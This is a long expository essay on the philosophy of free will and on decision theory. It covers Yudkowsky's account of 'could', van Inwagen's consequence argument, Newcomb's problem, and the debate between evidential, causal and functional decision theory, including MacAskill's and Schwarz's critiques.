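Yudkowsky suggests that human brains plan in a broadly similar way, and that we experience the labels as facts about the world. A state labeled "reachable" feels like somewhere we can go. He thinks the two intuitions clash because people who hear that the universe is deterministic translate this as "all actions except one are impossible", and so label as ruled out options that their planning has already marked reachable.

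Yudkowsky recommends saying "I could reach this state by taking this action, if I wanted", and treats "if I wanted" as the key phrase. Asher could have driven off the cliff, if Asher had wanted to. This is true even if a complicated fact about what Asher's brain will and will not choose makes it physically impossible that Asher would do so. Yudkowsky warns against mixing this sense of "could" with another, which expresses a small probability. In that second sense, "I could have a heart attack at any time" is true of many people who could not have one any time they wanted to.

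*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* offers a rival explanation, based on results in computer science showing that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will output. In general, one has to run the program, and it may never stop. The essay identifies could-ness with this unknowability. That seems to describe the heart-attack sense of "could" better than Asher's. Anyone can predict the program in the table, yet it still has to label three moves reachable. And a person who doesn't know the answer to a long multiplication does not feel free to choose it. *The Ultimate Source* (Yudkowsky, 2008) combines the two ideas, saying that we feel free when we don't yet know what we will decide and our planning has labelled the options reachable.

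A reader objected that the account leaves out most of the things people could do, because people never consider them. On most mornings, Asher drives past the cliff without thinking about swerving, and so never labels it reachable, but Asher could still have swerved. The account can probably meet this objection if "reachable" covers any action Asher would have labelled reachable after considering it, but that definition relies on another counterfactual.

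The third column of the table poses a harder problem, because the program has to work out what would follow if it output "swerve", although its own code guarantees that it won't. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so "If the program outputs 'swerve', Asher wins the lottery" is true. A program that could prove it would not swerve, and that accepted any statement of this form it could prove, could fill in the table with nonsense. It needs a stricter sense of "if", which is could_C again, and *Possibility and Could-ness* does not say what that sense is. Anyone designing an agent that reasons about its own choices faces the same technical problem.

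### "Me" against "Physics"

Part of the conflict comes from a picture that *Thou Art Physics* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes as a diagram in which two causes, "Me" and "Physics", compete to determine one effect, "Future". In this picture, if physics completely determines the future, there is nothing left for me to do. Yudkowsky thinks that people rarely believe this explicitly, but that they assume it in the background, which makes certain arguments seem reasonable. His example is a press release announcing that a brain scan shows your brain makes your choices and you don't.

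The hidden assumption in the cliff exercise is that "physics decides" competes with "I decide". Yudkowsky replaces it with a diagram in which I am part of physics. Nobody wonders whether a hand or its fingers, thumb and palm picked up a cup, because everyone can see that a hand consists of those parts. Nobody can picture atoms making up a person in the same way, so it is easier to think that a decision must be made by either the person or the atoms. For the program in the table, we can explain the output by the scores or by the voltages in the chip that ran it, and both explanations hold because the voltages are how the chip compares the scores.

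Ancient philosophers knew a relative of this mistake as the idle argument. A sick man reasons that fate has settled whether he will recover, so he needn't call a doctor. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that fate may have settled that he recovers by calling one. The commenter who proposed could_C makes the same distinction about a student who sees no point in studying for an exam. The outcome can be fixed regardless of what the student does, or fixed given what the student does. Determinism implies that one of these is true but not which one, and the student's conclusion follows only if the outcome is fixed regardless of what they do.

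Yudkowsky goes further and claims that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world that a person controls. He jokingly calls this view "Requiredism". If thoughts did not lead to actions in some lawful way, Asher's wish to stay alive could not keep the car on the road. The philosopher R. E. Hobart defended much the same view in his 1934 article *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*.

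The phrase "if I wanted" has a longer history. David Hume described liberty in 1748 as a power of acting or not acting according to what the will determines, and G. E. Moore suggested in 1912 that "I could have" often means "I should have, if I had chosen". Compatibilism is the general view that free will is compatible with determinism. One of Yudkowsky's early readers told him that his position was almost exactly classical compatibilism, and that the reader had held it too until he took a course on free will. Yudkowsky adds to the older view an explanation of why people feel a conflict. He had set this as homework in *Dissolving the Question*, which asked readers to trace, step by step, the mental processes that produce the whole debate about free will, without arguing for either side.

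### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen set out his argument that free will is incompatible with determinism most fully in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. We have no choice about the laws or about what happened before we were born, so we have no choice about their consequences, including our own acts.

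One version of the argument uses the symbol N, where Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p is true. The argument needs two rules. Rule α is that if p is necessarily true, then Np. Rule β is that if Np and N(if p then q), then Nq. Let P be a complete description of the world before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and S the statement that Asher stays on the road.

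1. Necessarily, if P and L are both true, then S is true. This follows from determinism.
2. Therefore N(if P, then if L then S), by rule α.
3. NP, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
4. Therefore N(if L then S), by rule β.
5. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
6. Therefore NS, by rule β. Asher had no choice about staying on the road.

This argument doesn't rely on the diagram with two competing causes. Van Inwagen thinks human beings are material objects, so he can agree that Asher is part of physics and still make the argument. Correcting the diagram removes one reason for thinking that determinism rules out free will, but it doesn't answer van Inwagen's.

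The compatibilist has to reject a premise or a rule, and Yudkowsky's "if I wanted" suggests rejecting rule β. Suppose that having no choice about something means that nobody who tried to make it false would succeed. Asher would fail if he tried to change the remote past or the laws, or to break the logical connection between past, laws and present. But if Asher tried to swerve, the car would swerve. On this reading, the argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false, so rule β must be invalid. The compatibilist therefore denies that having no choice about the past, the laws and what they entail implies having no choice about the act.

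David Lewis, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), objected to the fifth step instead. He distinguished two abilities. Nobody can perform an act that would itself break a law of nature, such as throwing a stone faster than light. But perhaps Asher was able to do something such that, if Asher had done it, some law would have been broken slightly earlier, in the run-up to the decision. Lewis thought it incredible to claim the first ability, but he thought compatibilists need only the second.

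Another objection to rule β has nothing to do with determinism. Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that rules α and β together imply something false. Suppose I have a coin and could toss it but don't. The coin doesn't land heads, and I had no choice about that, since I couldn't have made it land heads. For the same reason, I had no choice about its not landing tails. The rules then imply that I had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But I did, because I could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N. Roughly, Np now requires that nobody could have done anything that might have made p false. Tossing the coin might have made it land heads, so the counterexample no longer works. Critics complain that he again supports the rule by appealing to intuition, even though his intuition about the original rule was wrong.

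Van Inwagen's side has a good reply to the view that "I could" means "I would if I wanted to". The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological fear of red sweets. The man would take one if he chose to, but his fear makes him unable to choose to. It seems wrong to say that he could take one, even though he would if he wanted to. Yudkowsky's account seems to give the same wrong answer, since it allows that Asher could jump even if Asher's brain will never choose to.

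The planning program suggests a repair. Asher's decision not to swerve depends on an evaluation that would have come out differently for different reasons. Asher would have swerved if a lorry had been coming head-on and there had been a field instead of a cliff. The man's fear, by contrast, removes the red sweets from consideration whatever the reasons for taking one. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility around a similar idea in 1998, although their theory does not require that the person could have done otherwise. The repair makes the account more plausible, but it gives up the simple formula "if I wanted", and it will not persuade anyone who finds rule β more obvious than any analysis of "could".

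### Does the answer depend on physics?

The commenter who complained about the search for a single right answer on free will was objecting to Yudkowsky, who, according to the commenter, assumes a deterministic universe and concludes that the feeling of freedom is an illusion. But nobody can establish by reasoning alone whether the universe is deterministic, and "Asher could have swerved, because the universe isn't deterministic" is also a consistent position.

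The complaint gets Yudkowsky's conclusion wrong. In the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*, he says that explaining deliberation is not the same as explaining it away, and asks where the illusion is supposed to be. People deliberate without knowing what they will choose, and the deliberation determines the choice.

Another of Yudkowsky's defenders answers the worry about determinism by saying that the account holds under any physics. We can check this by making the program ignore the scores one time in a hundred and pick a move at random. It still labels three moves reachable and works out where each would lead. So if the account explains why a deterministic planner would have the intuition that it could swerve, it also explains why an indeterministic one would.

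But the reply covers only part of the question. In the could_B sense, whether Asher could have swerved depends on physics. With the lottery, the program could_B swerve, since running it again from the same starting point might produce a different move. Physicists have not settled whether our universe is deterministic. The textbook version of quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events, while the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky favours, is deterministic. The commenter is right that reflection alone cannot settle this.

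An indeterministic universe might not give Asher the ability that the intuition seemed to promise. If a random event in a driver's brain sent the car over the cliff, the driver would have suffered an accident, and most people would not call that exercising an ability. Robert Kane, who thinks that free will requires indeterminism, tried to avoid this result by locating the indeterminism in decisions where a person is torn between two options and has reasons for both. Whichever they choose, they act for reasons they accept as their own. Asher had no reason to swerve, so this was not such a decision. Kane would say that Asher's freedom that morning came from earlier decisions that shaped Asher's character. One reader of *Thou Art Physics* pointed out that Yudkowsky had not addressed this kind of view. Showing that the feeling of freedom doesn't require indeterminism does not refute Kane's claim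 that free will does.

The question about Asher therefore has several right answers, one of which depends on unsettled physics. People who accept all of them can still disagree about which sense of "could" matters when we blame somebody. Using subscripts to separate the senses doesn't settle that disagreement, just as it didn't settle the one about the noise ordinance.

People also disagree about how much the planning program explains. One defender uses a chess engine as the model, since it searches moves it will never make. He grants that nobody has given people a list of legal moves, as the rules of chess do for the engine, but he treats this as an enormously difficult empirical problem, separate from the philosophical confusion. A critic answers that it is too early to separate the two without even a rough sketch of how people do it, because researchers who try to write one may find they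 are still confused. The critic seems right that the human case remains unsolved. Still, the program is a counterexample to the claim that a deterministic system has no use for a category of things it could do.

### Conflicts between people and within them

Kwa's method requires one person to hold both intuitions, which would be difficult if some people had only compatibilist intuitions and others only incompatibilist ones. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2026) argues that for long-standing philosophical questions the conflict lies mainly within individuals. His evidence comes entirely from earlier studies, none of which was designed to test this idea, and includes his re-analysis of data from several of them.

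The largest study of free will in his review, by Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues (2019), had 5,268 participants in several regions. The researchers described a deterministic universe and asked whether a person in it has free will. About half said yes, and the split was similar in every region. Half of humanity may have one intuition and half the other, or nearly everyone may have both and have to pick one to answer the survey.

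A study by Oisín Deery, Taylor Davis and Jasmine Carey (2015) helps tell these apart because its participants rated each statement separately and could agree with both sides. According to four statements, deciding on the basis of your own values is enough to make you the ultimate source of your decisions. According to four others, you must also have had the final say about what those values were. Knobe averaged each participant's ratings for each set. Most participants agreed with both sets, and those who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other.

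This is suggestive, but some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, which would produce the same pattern. The statements are also about the source of a decision, whereas the cliff exercise is about whether Asher could have done otherwise.

A study of a different puzzle is less open to the first worry, because participants had to choose a single option. In the puzzle, an owner replaces the planks of a ship one by one, then builds a second ship from the old planks. David Rose and colleagues (2020) asked participants in 25 samples from 22 countries which ship was the original. In 13 of the samples, between 60% and 70% chose the repaired ship. Vilius Dranseika (2024) added the options "both" and "neither", and most participants chose "both". One of them wrote that they could see both points of view and remained undecided.

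Knobe also considers why people with the same two intuitions might give different answers. In his example, a town bans making music at home after midnight if anyone lives within 50 feet. A woman comes home late and sings almost inaudibly, which breaks the rule as worded but does nothing it was meant to prevent. In an experiment with cases like this, researchers offered participants money for giving the same answer as somebody else. This made participants more likely to follow the rule's wording, which suggests that people sometimes settle on an answer because they expect others to give it. People who do well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers are also more likely to say that determinism rules out free will. Knobe thinks they are probably drawn to the other answer too, but differ from other people in how they handle the conflict.

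He calls the evidence "moderate" and expects some exceptions. For example, people with less education were more likely to say that someone's obligations stay with the body after a brain swap. They may know less about what brains do, and so lack the intuition others have.

If Knobe is right, most people can do what the cliff exercise requires. Someone who insists that Asher obviously could not have swerved may still feel that Asher could have, and may have suppressed that intuition to give a consistent answer. Arguing with them only about the answer would overlook the suppressed intuition. The finding also makes surveys less useful for settling the question, since the percentages may show only how people choose when both answers attract them. It does not show that both intuitions are true. Knobe thinks that on some questions both will be true, in different senses, and on others they cannot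 both be. Even when they cannot, he argues, a conflict that most people share is evidence of an important problem.

His claim covers only questions that philosophers have debated for a very long time. It is less useful for the questions Soares's team was working on, such as what it takes for a mind to pursue a goal, because these had no well-known pair of intuitions to start from. Kwa says he got better at probing intuitions but never learned how to find them. When his teammates shared theirs, they seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable. He thinks a researcher needs an exciting confusion at this stage to have a way to approach the problem, but he doesn't know a reliable way to get one.

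## Newcomb's problem and the search for one correct decision theory

Decision theorists have worked on Newcomb's problem since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published it and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before you arrived, a predictor with an excellent record guessed which you would do. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nozick found that the people he asked split about evenly between the two choices, and that almost all of them thought the answer was obvious.

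The set-up is far-fetched, but in a review of the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), Spencer suggests that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. For example, a central bank chooses an inflation rate after the public has formed expectations about its choice.

### Two ways to do the sum

Eve follows evidential decision theory (EDT), so she chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Carl follows causal decision theory (CDT), so he chooses the act that would cause the best expected outcome. Both characters come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), which uses dollars to represent how much an agent values each result.

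Let p be the probability that the predictor is right. If Eve learned that she was going to take one box, she would expect to find the million in it with probability p. If she learned that she was going to take both, she would expect the million only if the predictor had made a mistake. So she values her options as follows:

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 to Eve and both boxes are worth $11,000, so she takes one box. The two values are equal when p = 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip for Eve to take one box. If the predictor is right 501 times in 1,000, for example, one box is worth $501,000 and both boxes are worth $500,000.

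Carl reasons that nothing he does now can affect what the predictor did earlier. Let q be the probability he gives to the opaque box being full. That probability is the same whichever act he considers:

one box: q × $1,000,000

both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Carl doesn't need the probabilities, because taking both pays more in each column of this table.

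| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One act dominates another if the first does better in every possible state of the world. The dominance principle forbids choosing a dominated act.

Eve and Carl both weigh outcomes by their probabilities and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Eve uses the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box, while Carl uses the probability that it would be full if he took one box. Carl's question is counterfactual, like the ones the planning program had to answer about moves it would never make.

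### The case for each side

Two-boxers sometimes imagine that the opaque box has a glass back and that a friend is standing behind it. She hopes you will take both boxes, whether she sees a million dollars or nothing. You know this without asking her, and it would be odd to ignore what a better-informed friend wants for you.

One-boxers reply that people like Eve end up richer. With a 99% accurate predictor, they average $990,000, while people like Carl average $11,000. One-boxers ask why Carl isn't rich if he is so clever. David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor had reserved the million for people she expected to choose irrationally. On this view, Eve is richer because the predictor gave her better options. Eve took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while Carl took $1,000 when his only alternative was nothing.

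Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody could design a problem to reward irrationality. For example, a predictor could give a million dollars to everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make alphabetical order a sensible way to decide. Newcomb's predictor, however, considers only which boxes people will take, so anyone who predictably takes only one box gets the million, however they reach that decision.

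They also ask what Carl would do if he heard about the problem in advance. If he were offered a contract binding him to take one box, he would sign it, because signing before the prediction would cause the predictor to fill the box. So Carl wants to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind, though he would still follow it whenever the predictor had already made her prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use, and some causal decision theorists accept that CDT does not. Carl has a fair defence, since signing a contract before the prediction and taking one box after it are different acts with different effects.

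Professional philosophers are still divided. Of the 931 faculty members in PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* from 2009, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured one box, and 47.4% gave some other response. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Excluding the 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough, 39.0% favoured both boxes, 31.2% one box, and 30.8% something else, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Including them lowers the shares to about 23% for both boxes and 19% for one. The 2020 survey also covered a broader population, so the differences from 2009 do not show that opinion changed.

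Specialists are less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the main sample favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. The post favours one-boxing and calls them "astonishingly wrong". The result could mean that the field trains its members in a shared mistake, or that one-boxing is a tempting error they learn to resist.

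### Questioning an assumption

Kwa, in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, suggests that the method of intuitions in tension may explain how people arrived at logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory (FDT), though he says he isn't sure. In his reconstruction, Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others started from two intuitions. The first was that principles such as dominance, which lead to CDT, seem to be requirements of rationality. The second was that a rational agent shouldn't lose predictably, as a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. Kwa thinks they eventually decided that maximising utility under one's priors, meaning the probabilities one starts with, was more important than following principles that people had considered rational.

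Yudkowsky and Soares question an assumption behind the dominance argument, which is that a choice settles only one physical event, the movement of the chooser's own body. If they had merely ranked the intuition for one-boxing above the intuition for two-boxing, two-boxers could rank them the other way and nobody would be less confused.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one knows what the other will display, and it makes little sense to imagine one working calculator showing 3159 while the other still shows 7336. They say that both calculators subjunctively depend on the same function. The calculators don't need a shared history, since humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could have built them independently. Not every correlation is a subjunctive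 dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

To predict Carl reliably, the predictor must have worked out what his way of deciding would lead him to do. Yudkowsky and Soares think she therefore has something like a twin of him in her mind. They think that when Carl imagines taking one box while the prediction stays the same, he is imagining that one of two calculators doing the same sum changes its answer while the other doesn't.

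Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), denies that CDT involves anything so strange. When Carl considers taking one box, he imagines that his decision procedure leads him to take one box. If the predictor expected him to take both, he is imagining a case where she was wrong. That case is possible if she is wrong one time in a hundred. So the calculator comparison needs more support when the predictor is fallible than when she is infallible.

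### The formula for FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in a common form. Each tells an agent to choose the act a that gives the highest value of an expression:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, E(V | …) is its expected value given what follows the bar, and x is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To compute do(Act = a), we set the act to a, recalculate everything we can reach by following the arrows out from it, and leave the rest unchanged.

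Fiona follows FDT. Her model of the world includes a variable, FDT(P, G, x), for the output of her decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. While Carl intervenes on a variable for what his body does, Fiona intervenes on this output, which has arrows in her graph to both her body and the prediction.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output of Fiona's decision procedure to "one box" gives the opaque box a 99% chance of being full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "both" gives the box a 1% chance of being full, for an expected $11,000. So Fiona takes one box. She doesn't think her choice sends a signal back in time. She knows in advance that she will take one box, and so that the opaque box is almost certainly full, but this doesn't tempt her to take the other $1,000 as well. When she considers taking both, she imagines her procedure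 giving a different answer, which the predictor would probably have foreseen.

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma with a copy of oneself. An agent and her copy sit in separate rooms, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation in place of the full box, and Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Carl defects because defecting earns him $1,000 more whatever his copy does. His copy reasons the same way, so they each get $1,000. Fiona treats her choice as fixing the output of the reasoning that she and her copy share, so she compares the outcome where both cooperate with the one where both defect, and she cooperates.

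### What separates FDT from EDT

Eve also takes one box and cooperates with her copy, and in Newcomb's problem she gets the same two numbers as Fiona. They choose differently in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion gains $1,000 by smoking and $1,000,000 by not dying of cancer.

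Suppose for simplicity that people smoke exactly when they have the lesion. Eve calculates an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, as in Newcomb's problem, so she refrains. This seems wrong, because refraining does nothing to protect her. Carl smokes, since smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whatever the chance that he has the lesion. Fiona also smokes. Her cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision, so her graph has no arrow from the output of her procedure to the disease.

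Philosophers had argued that a consistent agent must either take one box and refrain from smoking or take both boxes and smoke, because in each case something outside the agent's control settles the million and the agent decides only about the $1,000. An argument Yudkowsky made in 2010 suggests that Carl has a reason to treat the two problems differently. Carl would gladly sign a contract to take one box if he could do so before the prediction. But he would refuse to sign one that banned him from smoking, even before the cancer had a chance to spread, because it wouldn't improve his chances of survival.

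The smoking lesion illustrates the contrast clearly, but it is poor evidence against EDT. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent with the lesion would notice her craving for a cigarette. Once she accounts for the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT lets her smoke. For EDT to forbid smoking, the problem has to stipulate that she doesn't know her own desires. The stated correlation between smoking and the lesion is also false if Eve lives among other followers of EDT, since none of them smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is "badly confused" and that philosophers should abandon it.

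They prefer a case in which knowing her own desires doesn't help Eve. She has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends Eve a letter if and only if either her house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or her house has termites and she will refuse to pay. The letter explains all this. Once Eve has read it, learning that she will pay would be good news, because it would mean she has no termites, so she pays. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever their houses are free of termites. Carl and Fiona both refuse.

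Fiona differs from both Carl and Eve in a problem based on an example by Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. Being left to die would cost her $1,000,000. Once in the city, Carl would gain nothing by paying, and Eve would consider it bad news to learn that she had paid. Both know this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Fiona pays because the driver's decision depended on what her decision procedure would do in the city.

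| Problem | Eve (EDT) | Carl (CDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both | takes one box |
| Dilemma with a copy | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Smoking lesion | refrains | smokes | smokes |
| Termite letter | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Rescue in the desert | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares think these results show that FDT does better than either rival. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, replies that few supporters of EDT or CDT agree that their own theory goes wrong in such cases. He knows of no case where he thinks CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad verdict. He recommended letting Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

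### The bomb

Fiona pays the driver when she is already safe in the city. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case with the same structure and a much worse result.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to find out which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict any of your actions again.

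Fiona takes Left. We can see why by comparing two rules. An agent who always takes Right pays $100 every time, while an agent who always takes Left pays nothing but burns to death in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor makes a mistake. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, always taking Left is the better rule as long as D/10²⁴ is less than 100. D would therefore have to be at least $10²⁶, very roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year, before Left stopped being the better rule.

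MacAskill objects that you are no longer choosing a rule, since you can already see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of the outcome of every option to choose the one with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle by recommending that you burn to death rather than pay $100. He considers this worse than any of the initially implausible recommendations of EDT or CDT.

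Demski replies in the comments using updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. An agent who follows UDT chooses the policy (a rule for responding to whatever she may observe) with the highest expected value according to her prior. MacAskill mentions the predictor's failure rate when he describes the case, so the case includes the possibility of finding no bomb, and Demski thinks we may take that possibility into account. An agent disposed to take Left would almost never see the bomb. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should specify clearly how agents are put into it.

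MacAskill had anticipated part of this answer. Suppose I initially think I prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then taste both and find I prefer hummus. Judging by my prior seems to mean that I should still choose avocado. Demski answers that "choose whichever you turn out to like" is also a policy, and that it does better, judged by the prior, than "choose avocado whatever happens". His answer is convincing about sandwiches. Choosing the best policy usually gives the same result as responding to evidence in the ordinary way, but the results differ in cases like the bomb, where someone has predicted how you will respond to what you see.

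Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, then you see a bomb only because the predictor made a mistake, and UDT would have you take Right. The case is a problem only if the simulation also saw a bomb, but then you may be the simulation. A purely selfish person could then take Right, reasoning that a simulation's choice has no consequences for the simulation, whereas a real person who takes Left will burn. UDT doesn't allow for this kind of selfishness. The commenter concludes that one version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as a theory for humans, though perhaps not as a design for an AI system. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stating that the prediction was about what you would do on seeing a bomb.

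Schwarz gives a less dramatic example, in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

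He also describes a case in which Fiona's disposition doesn't protect her. She is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to think her father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended not having children, she would probably not exist, and she would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So she has the child and is miserable, while Carl decides not to have one and avoids that misery.

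One response accepts that Fiona has the better disposition but denies that she performs the better act. MacAskill suggests using CDT to evaluate both dispositions and acts. Becoming someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas could then be best, because other people can tell what you are like, even though defecting would be the right act. Schwarz similarly argues that someone who wants agents that refuse blackmail can give them CDT and a strong sense of pride, so that they would rather face ruin than give in. On this view, the one-boxers' point about bank balances supports having a certain character, but they need a further argument to show which act is rational.

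### When do two systems compute the same function?

Fiona takes one box because the predictor has in effect computed her decision procedure. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve computing their decision procedures. The predictor might know only where you come from, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Or the predictor might have painted the transparent box your favourite shade of green, knowing you will find it hard to leave behind. Even if these methods worked only slightly better than chance, they would still create a Newcomb problem, and Eve would still take one box. Fiona would apparently treat the correlation as she treats the lesion, and take both.

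Demski suggested to MacAskill that supporters of FDT could accept this. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its appeal, because people who favour one-boxing don't seem to do so because of how the predictor makes her predictions. This objection is strong against anyone who adopted FDT because one-boxers get rich. It is weaker against someone who was persuaded by the calculator example, since nationality is more like a calculator being pink than like a calculator adding 6288 and 1048.

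MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes a different function from ours if the minus sign means the same thing there as here, but the same function in a different notation if the sign means the opposite. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which is true. Whether the predictor ran your algorithm, and therefore what you should do, would then depend on how somebody chose to interpret her.

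This example may not be as damaging as it looks. Whichever way we read the minus signs, someone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, and that seems to be the kind of dependence Fiona needs. MacAskill's related worry, that there are too many possible interpretations, is harder to answer. On many accounts of computation, a physical system computes a function if we can match its states to the steps of the computation, and with enough ingenuity we can find such a match for almost any system. If some process in the American economy happened to match Fiona's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy would be different if she took both boxes.

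He also argues that FDT must draw a sharp line where there isn't one. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts a million in it. Under FDT, Fiona should treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. But if the mechanism is replaced step by step with something increasingly like a person who examines the lesion and infers what people will do, at some point a tiny change must switch Fiona's choice.

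Demski replies that some of the vagueness was deliberate, because FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for a group of theories. He thinks that UDT is clear enough for single-agent problems, and that questions about how agents relate to the programs they run are a problem for other theories too. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be correct if we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. That may be true, but MacAskill asked when we are entitled to make that assumption.

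### If arithmetic had been different

To evaluate taking both boxes, Fiona has to suppose that her decision procedure outputs "both". If it in fact outputs "one box" on those inputs, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so she is asking what would be true if a mathematical fact were false. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible first half a counterpossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

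The planning program faced a similar difficulty, and Schwarz explains why it is serious for FDT. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows from it. But everything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona reasoned this way, she could conclude that if she took both boxes, the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square.

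She might try supposing that her procedure gives a different answer while staying certain of elementary arithmetic. But elementary arithmetic entails the procedure's actual answer, so she would be denying something that follows from what she is certain of, and her degrees of belief would violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear what else she should hold fixed. Schwarz asks whether her procedure's answers to other decision problems should stay the same.

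Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also think about how their choices bear on other people's predictions, which is all that Fiona needs. These comparisons give some reason for hope, but mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while Fiona may be almost certain that her procedure outputs "one box" and still has to say what would follow if it didn't.

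Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem in their calculations by giving Fiona the graph G. This leaves FDT incomplete, because its formula determines what to do only once we have a graph. Fiona takes one box because there is an arrow from her procedure to the prediction, and she can smoke because there is no arrow from her procedure to the cancer. In both cases Yudkowsky and Soares decided where the arrows went. Carl needs a graph too, but Pearl explained how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. MacAskill therefore calls FDT a "promissory note".

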